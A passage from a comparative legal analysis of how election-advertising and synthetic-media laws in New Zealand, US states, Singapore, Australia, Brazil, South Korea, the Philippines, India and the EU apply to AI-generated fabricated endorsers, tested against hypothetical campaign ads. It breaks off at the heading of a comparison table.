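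The ruling closest to a fabricated endorser concerned a real person, Jacinda Ardern, then Labour's leader. A Facebook ad for the Make New Zealand Great Again Party showed her beside a statement in quotation marks that her party would end child poverty through abortion. The New Zealand Law Society's *Online election ad ruled misleading for Jacinda Ardern quotes* reports that the authority upheld a complaint because the ad appeared to contain her actual words. The nurse ad also attributes a made-up statement to a particular speaker, and a complainant could argue that inventing the speaker too does not make the quotation any more genuine.

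New Zealand seems to have no published ruling on AI-generated people in political ads, including from the 2026 election campaign, though parties have used them. The National Party ran AI-made ads in 2023. When the NZ Herald asked about them, Lindsay Mouat, who led the Association of New Zealand Advertisers, said that how an advertiser made an ad was "irrelevant" and that what mattered was whether it misled. On that approach, the nurse ad and the actor ad should get the same ruling.

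More recently, the ACT Party used AI-generated people, including a Māori couple. Shaw's *Use of AI imagery in ads not misleading, MP says* quotes the party's defence that it "would never use an actor or AI to impersonate a real person". That answers a complaint about deepfakes, but not the possibility that voters take the couple for actual Māori supporters of a party that had promoted the Treaty Principles Bill, a disputed measure on the treaty between Māori and the Crown. Still, a picture of a couple makes a much vaguer claim than the nurse does, and the authority might reasonably treat it as illustration.

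The authority's tolerance of political opinion would be another obstacle to a complaint about the nurse ad. According to Scoop's *Advocacy Ad For ACT Party Didn’t Breach Code*, its chair dismissed a complaint about an ACT ad, writing that parties shouldn't be "unnecessarily fettered by a technical or unduly strict interpretation" of the rules. In *ASA cops out again*, the media lawyer Steven Price (2026) accused the authority of letting parties off by labelling misleading claims as opinion, after it dismissed a complaint that seemed to concern National's "Triple Your Taxes" ad. "I'm voting for Lee" does sound like opinion, but whether the woman who says it is a nurse, or even a real person, is a question of fact, so the complaint would do best to concentrate on that.

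Even a successful complaint might do the campaign little harm. In the 2026 campaign the authority ruled against another National ad, and Lynch reports in *Labour accuses National of misleading voters after advertising ruling* that the party can't use the ad again in its current form. A party that had already shown the nurse to most of the voters it wanted to reach could stop using her and lose little.

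## United States laws on AI-generated campaign media

The consumer rule on testimonials and the state endorsement laws don't mention AI, but by June 2026 more than 30 states had synthetic-media election laws, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. These laws require labels on AI-generated campaign content, restrict it or ban it. Label requirements are the most common. Maryland and Texas ban realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia give people something like a property right in their own face and voice, so a candidate imitated in an AI ad could sue much as a company sues over a copied trademark.

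Many of these laws don't cover the nurse ad, because legislators were mainly worried about deepfakes of politicians.

### What triggers each law

For fabricated endorsers, the remedy matters less than the trigger, meaning what the media must show or contain before the law applies. Four triggers are in use:

- The media depicts a candidate.
- The media depicts a real individual, whether or not that person is a candidate.
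- The media shows an event that did not happen.
- The sponsor made or substantially altered the content with AI, whatever it shows.

It is hard to say how many states use each trigger. The Wiley Rein alert sorts the laws by remedy. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* covers 24 states and includes some laws that aren't about elections, and it gives names and effective dates but not triggers. The candidate trigger is probably common, since WashU Law writes that many of the laws target content that falsely shows candidates saying or doing things.

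A California law in force from 2023 is an example of the candidate trigger. *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* (McCoy and Ovtchinnikova, 2024) describes the law as banning "materially deceptive" audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election. A law like this would cover neither the nurse ad nor the criminals ad, because Lee doesn't appear in either.

Texas bans making a deepfake video and causing its distribution within 30 days of an election, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. It defines a deepfake as a video made with intent to deceive that "appears to depict a real person performing an action" that never occurred. Washington State's law covers a "realistic but false" image, recording or video of an individual. Minnesota bans deepfakes that lack the depicted person's consent. WashU Law calls this a ban on deepfakes of candidates, but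 McCoy and Ovtchinnikova list "the depicted individual" separately from injured candidates among those who may ask for an injunction, which suggests that the law protects other people too.

New York requires a label on realistic media that "depicts a scenario that did not actually occur". California's AB 2355, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring a label for AI use alone. WashU Law reports that political committees must add the line "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence".

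| Trigger | Nurse ad | Criminals ad | Avatar account | Actor ad | Re-voiced ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate depicted (California, 2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Real individual depicted (Texas) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Not unless the figure copies the supporter |
| Event that did not happen (New York) | Yes | Yes, unless it is satire | Yes, for realistic AI-made posts | Probably not | Yes |
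| AI-made content (California, AB 2355) | Yes | Yes | Only if a committee runs it | No | Yes |

### The real-person requirement

The first two rows of the table share a real-person requirement, and it is the main reason that synthetic-media laws miss fabricated endorsers.

Texas's definition could be read to cover the nurse ad. It includes a video that "appears to depict" a real person, and the ad deceives viewers by making them think they are watching a real nurse. But "a real person performing an action" most naturally means an actual person whom the video misrepresents. The wider reading would also cover the actor ad, because the definition as McCoy and Ovtchinnikova give it doesn't mention AI, and a court would hesitate to treat every scripted testimonial as a deepfake. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova think the statute's reach is limited anyway, because it appears to exempt audio and display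 ads.

California's 2023 law and Washington's law had a less obvious version of the same requirement. Both depended on whether a reasonable person would get a fundamentally different impression from the altered material than from the original. A court can make that comparison for a doctored speech but not for the nurse ad, because no one filmed an original.

Legal writing on deepfakes also tends to leave out invented people. Paget's *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, a 2024 note in the Fordham Law Review, first describes deepfakes as media showing fake events, which could include an endorsement by an invented nurse. But its explanation of how people make deepfakes starts from photographs and voice clips of a particular individual, and its examples are Barack Obama, Harry Truman and an unnamed political candidate. A law that used "deepfake" in this narrower sense would not cover the nurse.

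There are decent reasons for the requirement. A real person whom an ad misrepresents can testify that she never said the words, and has a motive to go to court. The requirement also spares uses of AI that mislead hardly anyone. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released a video of an imagined second Biden term, with invented news clips of an invasion of Taiwan and a financial collapse, and the words "Built entirely with AI imagery" in small print. Paget counts such vivid illustrations of what a political choice might lead to among the benefits of synthetic media, along with lower costs. Labels can also hurt candidates. Viewers in the New York University experiment rated candidates lower when their ads carried one, and a campaign might not want to risk that for something as minor as an AI-generated handshake.

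But these reasons justify exempting imagined futures and stock footage, not testimonials that voters will take as real. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, said in City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), "The means of deception matters less than the deception itself". He was talking about cloned voices of politicians, but the remark applies at least as well to an invented voter.

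The requirement also gives campaigns an easy way to avoid the law. Suppose Lee's campaign wants a local nurse in its ad and considers cloning one from her hospital's website. A lawyer in Minnesota would warn that she hasn't consented. The campaign could then use the same software to generate a nurse who doesn't exist, and the ad would be just as persuasive, with no real person to object.

Whether the re-voiced ad depicts a real individual can depend on the voice the campaign uses. If the figure on screen speaks in a stock voice, the ad depicts no real individual. If the campaign clones the supporter's own voice, the ad arguably depicts her, and her consent keeps it outside Minnesota's ban.

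### Cuomo's video under New York's law

The definition in New York's law does not require the media to depict a real person, so the law is the best test of whether a synthetic-media law can deal with invented supporters. Cuomo's "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani" video is a useful example because it shows both a deepfake of a candidate and a crowd of fabricated endorsers.

The rule is subdivision 5 of section 14-106 of the Election Law. In the text that the legal reference site FindLaw publishes, current to 1 January 2026, it requires a label when all of the following are true:

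1. Someone distributes or publishes a political communication that includes "materially deceptive media".
2. The media has a convincing appearance, "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person".
3. It depicts a scenario that did not occur, or significantly alters one that did.
4. Someone created it with AI, other software or similar technology.
5. The distributor has "actual knowledge" that it is materially deceptive.
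6. No exemption applies.

Cuomo's campaign published the video by posting it on its own account, even though it was online for only five minutes. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in 2024 that the statute doesn't define "political communication", but a campaign's video about its opponent must be one.

The first serious dispute is over realism. A city in flames and a crowd of criminals pouring out of a cell do not look like news footage. However, a communication only has to *include* deceptive media, so one convincing shot would be enough, and the opening scene of Mamdani walking through the streets might qualify. Because the law says "visually or audibly", a convincing voice could also be enough, even with unrealistic images. In May 2026 Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor, posted a cartoon in the style of South Park in which AI versions of Governor Kathy Hochul's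 and Mamdani's voices said things neither had said. Nobody could mistake the drawings for reality, but City & State reported that the voices sounded like the two politicians.

A strict court could make the requirement that media be "indistinguishable" from reality very hard to meet. In the video test by Shykula and colleagues, viewers spotted about half of the synthetic speakers, and a defendant might argue that a fake detected that often doesn't meet the requirement. If the court agreed, the law would cover only the most convincing fakes.

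The footage meets both the scenario and technology conditions. AI generated it, Mamdani never released a crowd of prisoners, and the pimps and drug dealers never gave their testimonials.

**Actual knowledge.** The excuse TheWrap reported, that a junior staff member posted the video by accident, is weaker than it sounds because this condition concerns what the distributor knew about the video, not whether anyone meant to post it. People who make a video of an opponent emptying a jail know that the event didn't happen. The campaign could better argue that it never thought the video could fool anybody, so it can't have known that the video met the realism condition.

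The original 2024 version of the law covered distributors who knew or should have known, according to Greenberg Traurig. A second law that year changed the standard to actual knowledge, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. As with New York's rule on synthetic performers, a candidate who never asks the consultant whether the nurse is real may be in a better legal position than one who does.

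New York law would require Cuomo's video to include the words "This video has been manipulated", in type no smaller than any other text in it. Reports conflict about whether it had any label. Truthout's *Cuomo Under Fire for Islamophobic Comments as Campaign Deletes Racist AI Ad* (2025) reported that Common Cause New York, a watchdog group, thought the ad may have broken state law by not disclosing AI. But Cole (2026), in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, wrote that a 2025 Cuomo video, apparently this one, "was labeled as AI". If both are right, the video might have had an AI label but not the one in the statute. Blakeman's campaign got into a similar position when it added a "Made with AI" tag to its post on X after City & State asked about the cartoon, because the law requires the words to be in the video.

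The law exempts media that "constitutes satire or parody" but doesn't define either term. The exemption is probably Cuomo's best defence. The conservative outlet TheBlaze, which isn't neutral, called the video a satirical portrayal and quoted a line, apparently from the ad, welcoming a social worker in place of "some pesky cop" for victims of domestic abuse. The line is recognisably a joke about Mamdani's policies, whatever one thinks of the stereotypes.

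Still, a campaign doesn't qualify for the satire exemption just by calling its media satire. When Blakeman's spokesperson said the cartoon was satire and needed no disclaimer, the election lawyer Sarah Steiner answered that an average viewer could reasonably believe the audio was legitimate. "If you have to be that discerning to understand that it isn't real," she said, the result is misleading whatever the campaign calls it. By her test, Cuomo's video is safer than Blakeman's cartoon because viewers can easily tell that a pimp endorsing a mayor is made up.

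So Cuomo's video probably needed no label, though a court could reasonably disagree if it judged the video scene by scene and found the shots of Mamdani convincing and not especially funny. As of May 2026, no judge had settled how the provision works, and City & State called it "untested".

### Who can sue in New York

If Cuomo's campaign broke the law, Mamdani could have sued, because subdivision 5 allows a suit by a "candidate whose voice or likeness appears" in the media. The case would have gone to the state supreme court, New York's trial court, with priority on the calendar. The candidate must prove the use of deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence and can win an order stopping distribution, plus costs and lawyers' fees, but no damages. Since the campaign had already deleted the video, an order against it would have achieved little. TheBlaze reported that one copy posted by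 someone else got more than 2.5 million views.

The criminals ad amounts to the same video without Mamdani. Voters see the same invented endorsements, and the duty to label would be the same, but no candidate's voice or likeness appears, so Lee, whom the ad is meant to hurt, has no claim under subdivision 5.

The nurse ad shows the problem more clearly because the campaign can't defend it as satire. The ad realistically depicts a testimonial that never took place, AI made the pictures, and the campaign knows all this. New York law therefore seems to require Lee's campaign to add "This video has been manipulated". If the campaign leaves the line out, the rival can't sue because the rival isn't in the ad. Voters and the county's real nurses can't sue either.

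The remaining option is to complain to officials, as the state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, did in August 2026 when he took Blakeman's AI ads to the State Board of Elections (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). Subdivision 5 itself sets no fine for a missing label.

The re-voiced ad needs the same label as the nurse ad because the woman on screen never said the words. The supporter's consent doesn't affect the duty to disclose. On paper, that duty covers the avatar account more fully than any authorisation rule does, because it applies to any "person" regardless of spending and the definition includes text as well as pictures. An unpaid operator who posts an AI-generated photograph of the invented voter at a Lee rally should label it, but the rule can be enforced only if someone finds the operator.

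An ad in which an actor plays a nurse giving an invented testimonial arguably shows "a scenario that did not actually occur", and a campaign that edits the footage on a computer has created it "with software". Read literally, the law would require a label on almost every dramatization. A court would probably avoid this result by saying that the film accurately records a performance that took place, and that nobody has "manipulated" it.

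The word "manipulated" isn't very useful for the nurse ad either, because it suggests that somebody altered real footage. A viewer who reads it may wonder what the nurse originally said.

### Attempts to tighten New York's law in 2026

Hochul tried to replace labelling with a ban. Part S of her January 2026 budget bill would have barred campaigns and others from distributing media that they knew or reasonably should have known was materially deceptive, according to the New York State Assembly's *A10005 Summary*. Cole reports that the ban would have covered a 90-day period. The legislature removed Part S, which the final text marks "intentionally omitted" (New York State Legislature, 2026), and Hochul signed the budget without it on 27 May (LegiScan, *NY S09005*, 2026).

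Two bills went to the Assembly's election law committee during the year. The first, published in March (New York State Assembly, 2026), would keep the label and add a ban from the start of petition season until the day after the election. The ban would apply to deceptive media published to influence the result "without the express written consent of any depicted individual". As with Florida's endorsement law, it is unclear whether the ban would cover invented people, such as the nurse in the ad. The bill would take effect in January 2027.

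The other bill, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in July, is harsher. It would replace the labelling requirement with a ban on the media and remove the actual-knowledge condition. Offenders would pay up to $10,000 per offence plus three times what they spent on making and promoting the media, so someone who spent $100,000 on the nurse ad could owe $310,000. But the fine applies to those "found guilty" under the subparagraph that lets depicted candidates sue. As drafted, the bill would therefore make the nurse ad illegal but apparently leave no one able to bring a case that could lead to the fine. This looks like an oversight, in which the bill removed the real-person requirement from the definition but kept it in the remedy.

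In August, Hughes reported that New York still had no ban. The July bill quotes the current label rule, which legislators last amended in 2024.

### Intent, timing and exempt media

Even where a law's trigger fits a fabricated endorser, other conditions can exclude the case.

Many statutes require a particular intent. Under California's 2023 law, the distributor had to intend to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter into voting for or against the candidate. Texas and Minnesota require an intent to injure a candidate or to influence the result of an election. The nurse ad injures nobody, so it can meet only the second option in each law. A statute that always required intent to injure would not cover fakes that flatter a candidate. The criminals ad satisfies either option.

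Some state laws also apply only during a set period before an election, typically 60 to 120 days according to WashU Law. The period was 60 days in Washington State and, in 2023, in California, 90 days in Minnesota and 30 in Texas. These windows work reasonably well against a deepfake released just before the vote, when the candidate has no time to respond, but badly against an avatar account whose operator spends months making an invented voter familiar to followers. A 30-day window would cover only the last few weeks of that account's posts, after most of the deception has happened. New York's labeling rule has no such window.

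A disclaimer that media has been manipulated can also be a complete defence, as it is in Washington. California's 2023 law exempted media with such a disclaimer, but Minnesota's ban applies with or without one.

Most laws spare the companies that carry the ad:

- In Texas only the person who creates the video and causes its distribution is liable, so a site that merely hosts it is safe.
- In Washington an online service is liable only if it removes the disclaimer or adds synthetic media of its own, and licensed broadcast stations are exempt.
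- In New York a paid station or streaming service is exempt if it has consistent disclaimer requirements and gave them to the buyer. A website or newspaper is exempt when it first carries somebody else's content.

This is sensible, because a television station cannot find out whether the nurse exists any more easily than a voter can. But it puts almost all the liability on the sponsor, and when the sponsor is anonymous, as with the avatar account, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

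States also differ on who can enforce these laws. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reports that depicted candidates can sue in most states with such laws, that only the state can enforce Maryland's, and that California lets anyone sue. California's approach would let someone sue over the nurse ad, which otherwise has no plaintiff, but courts have since overturned some of the state's laws on deceptive election media. Penalties elsewhere range from small fines to prison.

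### Federal law

Federal law did not yet regulate AI-generated political ads in June 2026, according to the same alert, so a campaign for Congress deals mainly with state rules. Even those may not apply to it. Minnesota's ban covers federal candidates by its wording, but McCoy and Ovtchinnikova think it probably could not lawfully apply to communications about them. If Lee were running for the U.S. Senate, the nurse ad could be subject to no AI rule in some states that have one for governor's races.

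An earlier bill in Congress would have banned deceptive AI-generated audio and video about federal candidates and let the people shown in it sue. It had the same weakness as New York's law, because no one could sue over an ad that shows only an invented person, such as a fictional nurse.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voice clones count as an "artificial or prerecorded voice" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. McCoy and Ovtchinnikova explain that callers using such technology must have the recipient's express consent and identify themselves. The commission was responding to calls that faked a candidate's voice, but the Act's phrase covers artificial voices in general. A campaign that phones voters with the AI-generated voice of a made-up endorser, such as "Maria, a nurse at the county hospital", probably needs their consent first.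 It wouldn't need that consent if a volunteer read the same script in her own voice.

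## Laws on AI-generated campaign media in other countries

Like American states, other countries differ on whether their rules cover only media that depicts real people. Singapore's rule has this limit, unlike South Korea's. Brazil's explicitly includes fictitious people, and the European Union's could be read either way, depending on the meaning of "existing". Brazilian, Korean and European officials use "deepfake" for realistic AI media in general, including media that shows someone who never existed.

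### Rules that protect only real people

Singapore enacted its rule in October 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads* (2025). The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish certain online election ads during the election period. The ad must contain a realistic but false representation of "a candidate in the election saying or doing something", made at least partly by digital means. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* confirms that the ban applies only to ads that depict candidates. Lee appears in neither the nurse ad nor the criminals ad, so both are lawful under this rule.

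The bill covers even small changes to footage of candidates. Its illustrations of unlawful content include a video that inserts a long pause between two sentences a candidate really spoke, and another that moves a real speech from a vacant plot of land to a temple. Lee's campaign could therefore commit an offence by adding a pause to a rival's speech, but not by inventing a nurse as an endorser.

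This is partly because the remedy relies on someone who knows for certain what she did or didn't say, and the nurse ad has no such person. A candidate can ask the returning officer, the official in charge of the election, to issue a corrective direction. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration in the request commits an illegal practice.

South Australia protects private citizens as well as candidates. Section 115B in the *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* forbids AI-generated electoral ads in which a "simulated person" does something that the real person did not do. Written consent is a defence. A simulated person is a figure that "purports to be a depiction of a particular real person", or that resembles one so closely that someone who knew the real person would think it was probably them. For example, a campaign can't copy a nurse's likeness from her hospital's website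 for such an ad without her written consent.

The resemblance test also creates a risk for campaigns that invent people, because a generated face can look like a real person by chance. If colleagues of a real nurse at the local hospital would mistake the woman in the nurse ad for her, the campaign may have broken section 115B without knowing that she exists. The Act's defence for people who could not reasonably have known about the breach covers only those who took no part in deciding what the ad contained.

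### Fictitious people in Brazil

For the 2024 elections, Brazil's top electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, adopted a version of Article 9-C of the country's campaign advertising rules that bans certain synthetic media. The ban covers audio or video that helps or harms a candidacy by creating, replacing or altering the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person ("pessoa viva, falecida ou fictícia").

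This ban refers to invented people more directly than any other rule compared here. The nurse ad fits every part of the ban's description. So does the criminals ad, because the ban covers content that harms a candidacy even if the candidate doesn't appear in it. The ban applies "ainda que mediante autorização" (even with authorisation), so the supporter's consent would not make the re-voiced ad lawful.

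Another article in the same rules, Article 9-B, seems to imply that campaigns may use invented people. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's text requires whoever is responsible for campaign material to disclose multimedia content that AI created or altered. *Inteligência artificial e eleições de risco*, a set of training slides from the regional electoral court TRE-MT, quotes a further paragraph that extends this duty to chatbots and avatars a campaign uses to communicate with people. The campaign may not use them to simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. The slides describe a digital avatar as a fictional character, human-looking or not, made for communication.

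If Article 9-C bans every synthetic video of a fictitious person that favours a candidate, the paragraph on avatars permits little beyond text chatbots, still pictures and non-human characters. A court could reconcile the two by limiting the ban to fictitious people whom a campaign passes off as real. The nurse ad would be unlawful on either reading, but a synthetic woman in scrubs who introduces herself as Lee's AI assistant might be lawful on the narrower one.

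The court has read the ban strictly so far. A candidate had circulated a video in which AI made Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seem to declare themselves "Closed with Leitão". The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) held that the ban is objective, so nobody has to prove that such a video could mislead voters. The video faked endorsements by real people, but the reasoning would apply equally to a fictitious endorser, and it leaves little room for jokes. Esther Kim Varet's avatars would probably break the Brazilian rule even though they say they are fake, because they are synthetic people on video and they attack a candidate.

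The court added a blackout for the general elections of October 2026. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the judges unanimously banned modified content on social media in the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it. The ban covers free posts, reposts and paid promotion, but the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) limited it to new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure ("pessoa pública"). It therefore does not cover an unknown nurse. Article 9-C already covers her without a time limit, so the gap probably matters only for openly labelled avatars, which a campaign could keep posting up to election day.

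### South Korea's test of realism

Under Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, enacted in December 2023, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post realistic AI-made media for campaigning from 90 days before an election until election day. The ban covers "virtual sounds, images, or videos that are difficult to distinguish from reality", in the translation by Open Net Korea (2025), a group that filed a constitutional complaint against it in October 2025.

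The ban applies regardless of whom the media shows, so it covers the nurse ad. It also covers the re-voiced ad, because it has no exception for consent or for opinions that somebody really holds. It binds everybody, so an unpaid operator who posts a realistic AI photograph of an invented voter at a rally breaks it just as a party would. An AI-generated handshake in the background of an ad would presumably be unlawful too.

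That breadth seems to have been deliberate. Kim Young-bae, chair of the subcommittee that agreed the text, explained in The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* that lawmakers decided to allow the technology "during normal times" and ban it completely for the last 90 days before an election. He had expected more controversy.

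The criminals ad is a slightly harder case. Nobody would believe that a pimp had come forward to praise Lee, but the man on screen might look exactly like a real person on film. The Korean wording seems to concern whether the images look real, not whether the story is plausible, so the ad would probably be unlawful if the AI-generated footage was realistic enough.

Much of the public worry in South Korea has been about deepfakes of real politicians. In 2025, Lee Jae-myung's campaign promised a strict response to a video purportedly showing him swearing at his wife, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. The election commission has also acted against videos of invented people, though so far these have been newsreaders, not voters. One of its complaints concerned ten YouTube videos in which "AI-generated female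 announcers" presented news-style reports for or against particular candidates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. The complaint also covered pictures of candidates in prison uniforms.

A second case arose before the June 2026 local elections. Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, uploaded a fake news report that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that AI fabricated the anchor's face and voice as well as the story. The commission filed a complaint on 9 February, and Park withdrew two weeks later. The 90-day period for that election began only in early March, so the complaint can't have rested on the ban alone. It accused Park of distributing false information using deepfake technology, and the false information was the TIME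 story, so it may not have mattered whether the anchor was real.

The ban was in force for the same elections. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reports that Prime Minister Kim Min-seok reminded the public of it in April.

### Rules triggered by the use of AI

Section 115B of the South Australian Act doesn't stop the nurse ad, but section 115C would require a statement on it. The duty applies to any electoral ad containing pictures or sound that were generated wholly by AI, or that the advertiser made or altered with technology listed in regulations. Section 115C defines "depiction" to include a depiction of a real person, but it never uses the word again, and the definition looks like a leftover from section 115B. A defence lawyer might still argue from it that the duty covers only ads depicting real people.

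In a video, the statement must be audible for at least three seconds at the beginning or end and stay on screen for the whole ad. A ten-second clip of the nurse would therefore still show the written statement, but could leave out an authorisation line at the end of the video. The Act also avoids New York's problem of having nobody who can sue, because the electoral commissioner can ask the Supreme Court to order the ad withdrawn. The commissioner can act on an application, which apparently need not come from anyone the ad depicts. These sections take effect on a date the state government sets by proclamation.

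The Philippine election commission (COMELEC) adopted a similar trigger for the 2025 national and local elections. Its resolution took effect on 26 September 2024, according to NDV Law's *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, and COMELEC amended it that November. Chi (2024), in *Comelec releases guidelines on AI use in 2025 polls*, reports that candidates face penalties if they use AI in campaign materials without declaring it, or use it to spread disinformation about rivals or the electoral process. The ad in which the nurse praises Lee is unlawful because its use of AI is undeclared, whoever appears in it, even though her praise is not disinformation about a rival.

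The Daily Tribune (2024) reports that COMELEC planned to enforce the rule through its task force on election disinformation. If the task force finds undisclosed AI in campaign material on social media accounts, the candidate or party and their social media managers must explain why COMELEC should not file a complaint. This procedure suits the nurse ad well because the people who must explain know how the ad was made. Audio material needs a spoken disclosure at the beginning and the end, so a radio version of the nurse ad would need both. The same resolution prohibits "false amplifiers" such as fake accounts, and this ban would cover the avatar account more directly than any rule about pictures.

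India's rule is part of its regulations for online intermediaries, not an election law. Its IT ministry amended those regulations in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", as DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026) explains. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* quotes the definition, which requires that the content appear real and portray "any individual or event" in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

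The definition covers an AI-generated nurse who looks human, because it refers to "any individual" and compares that individual with natural persons in general. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* reports that the rules exempt routine editing done in good faith, so the definition probably leaves out the actor ad, even if an editor cleans up the footage on a computer.

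The weakness of the Indian rule is that it puts the duty to label on services that provide tools for making or spreading such content, not on Lee's campaign. A company that runs a video generator knows that its output is synthetic, but a social network that receives the finished ad may be no better than a viewer at recognizing this, unless the uploader tells it or the file carries a mark.

### The European Union and "existing persons"

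The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in all fields, requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that people would wrongly take for authentic or truthful. The nurse ad easily meets the second condition. It meets the first only if a woman who doesn't exist can resemble an existing person.

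The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the transparency duty began to apply. Under the guidelines, a simulated person falls within the definition if she resembles someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The term "persons" covers "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas". Content that defies the laws of nature, such as an elephant driving a car, is outside the definition.

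The European Commission's May draft already read "existing" to include people who could exist, but it mentioned avatars only in a footnote, as something the word "persons" could cover. Greenberg Traurig nevertheless told clients in *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) that the draft required a label "even if no real individual is depicted". The Commission took a firmer position in the final version by moving avatars into the main text.

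The guidelines don't bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. A campaign that wanted to fight the label would have a respectable case:

- In ordinary language, a made-up nurse is not an existing person.
- If "existing" means only "plausible", it adds almost nothing, because a flying sphinx already fails the test of appearing authentic.
- The guidelines themselves use "existing" in the ordinary sense elsewhere, as when they refer to an "existing politician".
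- To judge resemblance, the guidelines call for an objective comparison between the content and the person it simulates. An invented nurse gives the court nobody to compare her with. (The California and Washington laws that compared altered media with an original had the same difficulty.)

The Commission's best textual argument is probably the word "events". An AI video of a riot that never happened doesn't resemble any particular existing event. If "existing" always meant a specific real thing, the law would not cover invented riots or invented nurses, and legislators worried about disinformation are unlikely to have intended that. It makes more sense to read the phrase as referring to the kinds of people, places and events that exist. This reading also fits the Act's aim of reducing deception and manipulation as well as impersonation. The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail,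 but a court that cared mainly about the ordinary meaning of the words could easily reject it.

On the Commission's reading, the nurse ad needs a label whether or not the campaign meant to deceive anybody. The guidelines list "fully AI-generated actors" among the things likely to make content seem falsely authentic. One of their examples of a deepfake that gets no special treatment is a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product, and the nurse plays much the same role for Lee. The campaign might answer that viewers know ads use performers and don't expect authenticity. The guidelines do allow for audience expectations, but this would help with the couple at the kitchen table more than with the nurse.

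The re-voiced ad also needs the label. The guidelines require it for content that falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns how someone made the content and whether real people took part, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. The supporter's genuine opinion makes the ad more truthful, but it doesn't make the woman on screen authentic.

New York law exempts satire, but European law requires a disclosure even on an evidently satirical deepfake. The disclosure must not spoil the work. A European version of Cuomo's video would have to carry some notice, and Varet's avatars would probably comply just by reading their script. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that nobody has yet given detailed guidance on what this lighter disclosure should look like.

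The Act has a separate duty for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including politics. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The guidelines require the reviewer at least to check the facts. A campaign would therefore have difficulty claiming the exemption for the nurse's testimonial if AI wrote it for a leaflet, because an honest fact-check would show that she doesn't exist.

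#### Who must label, and from when

The duty to label falls on the "deployer", the person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. A campaign that generates the nurse itself is a deployer. If it commissions an agency and doesn't control whether or how the agency uses AI, only the agency is the deployer. As with New York's actual-knowledge rule, a campaign is safer if it doesn't ask whether AI was used, though here the agency is still responsible for labelling.

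The duty also covers content posted for free. Google and Meta no longer sell political ads in the Union, but a party that posts the nurse video on YouTube must still label it. The guidelines extend the duty to deployers outside the Union who foresee that people in the Union will see their content, for example because they post it on the globally accessible internet. Read literally, this covers an American campaign that posts the nurse video on YouTube, although a European authority seems very unlikely to pursue one.

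People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label. Under the guidelines, this exemption covers deepfakes that someone makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media. Someone who runs the avatar account alone, out of enthusiasm for Lee, can therefore leave it unlabelled. The exemption does not apply if the operator regularly earns money from the activity or acts on behalf of the campaign. Garina thought the draft might extend the labelling duty to individuals who publicly spread deepfakes on matters of public interest, but that reading is hard to defend under the final guidelines.

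Most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, delayed only the duty of companies that provide generators to put a machine-readable mark in their output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so this grace period has ended. Videos that campaigns made before August need no label, so a party that generated invented supporters in July can apparently keep showing them.

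The machine-readable mark partly makes up for the gaps in the labelling duty. It applies to synthetic content whether or not the content is a deepfake, so the argument about "existing persons" doesn't affect it, and companies must include it even when the customer is a private individual. But voters can't see the mark, so it helps them only if a platform or journalist looks for it and tells them what it means.

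The Union also has a voluntary code, published in June 2026, which the Commission and the member states' AI Board have since assessed as adequate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes three versions of an optional icon and gives advice on placing labels. The code adds no duties and leaves it to the guidelines to address which content the law covers, so a party couldn't learn from signing it whether the invented nurse needs a label. As with the American labels, viewers couldn't learn from an "AI" icon whether any nurse supports Lee.

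### The five cases under these rules

| Rule | Nurse ad | Criminals ad | Avatar account | Actor ad | Re-voiced ad |
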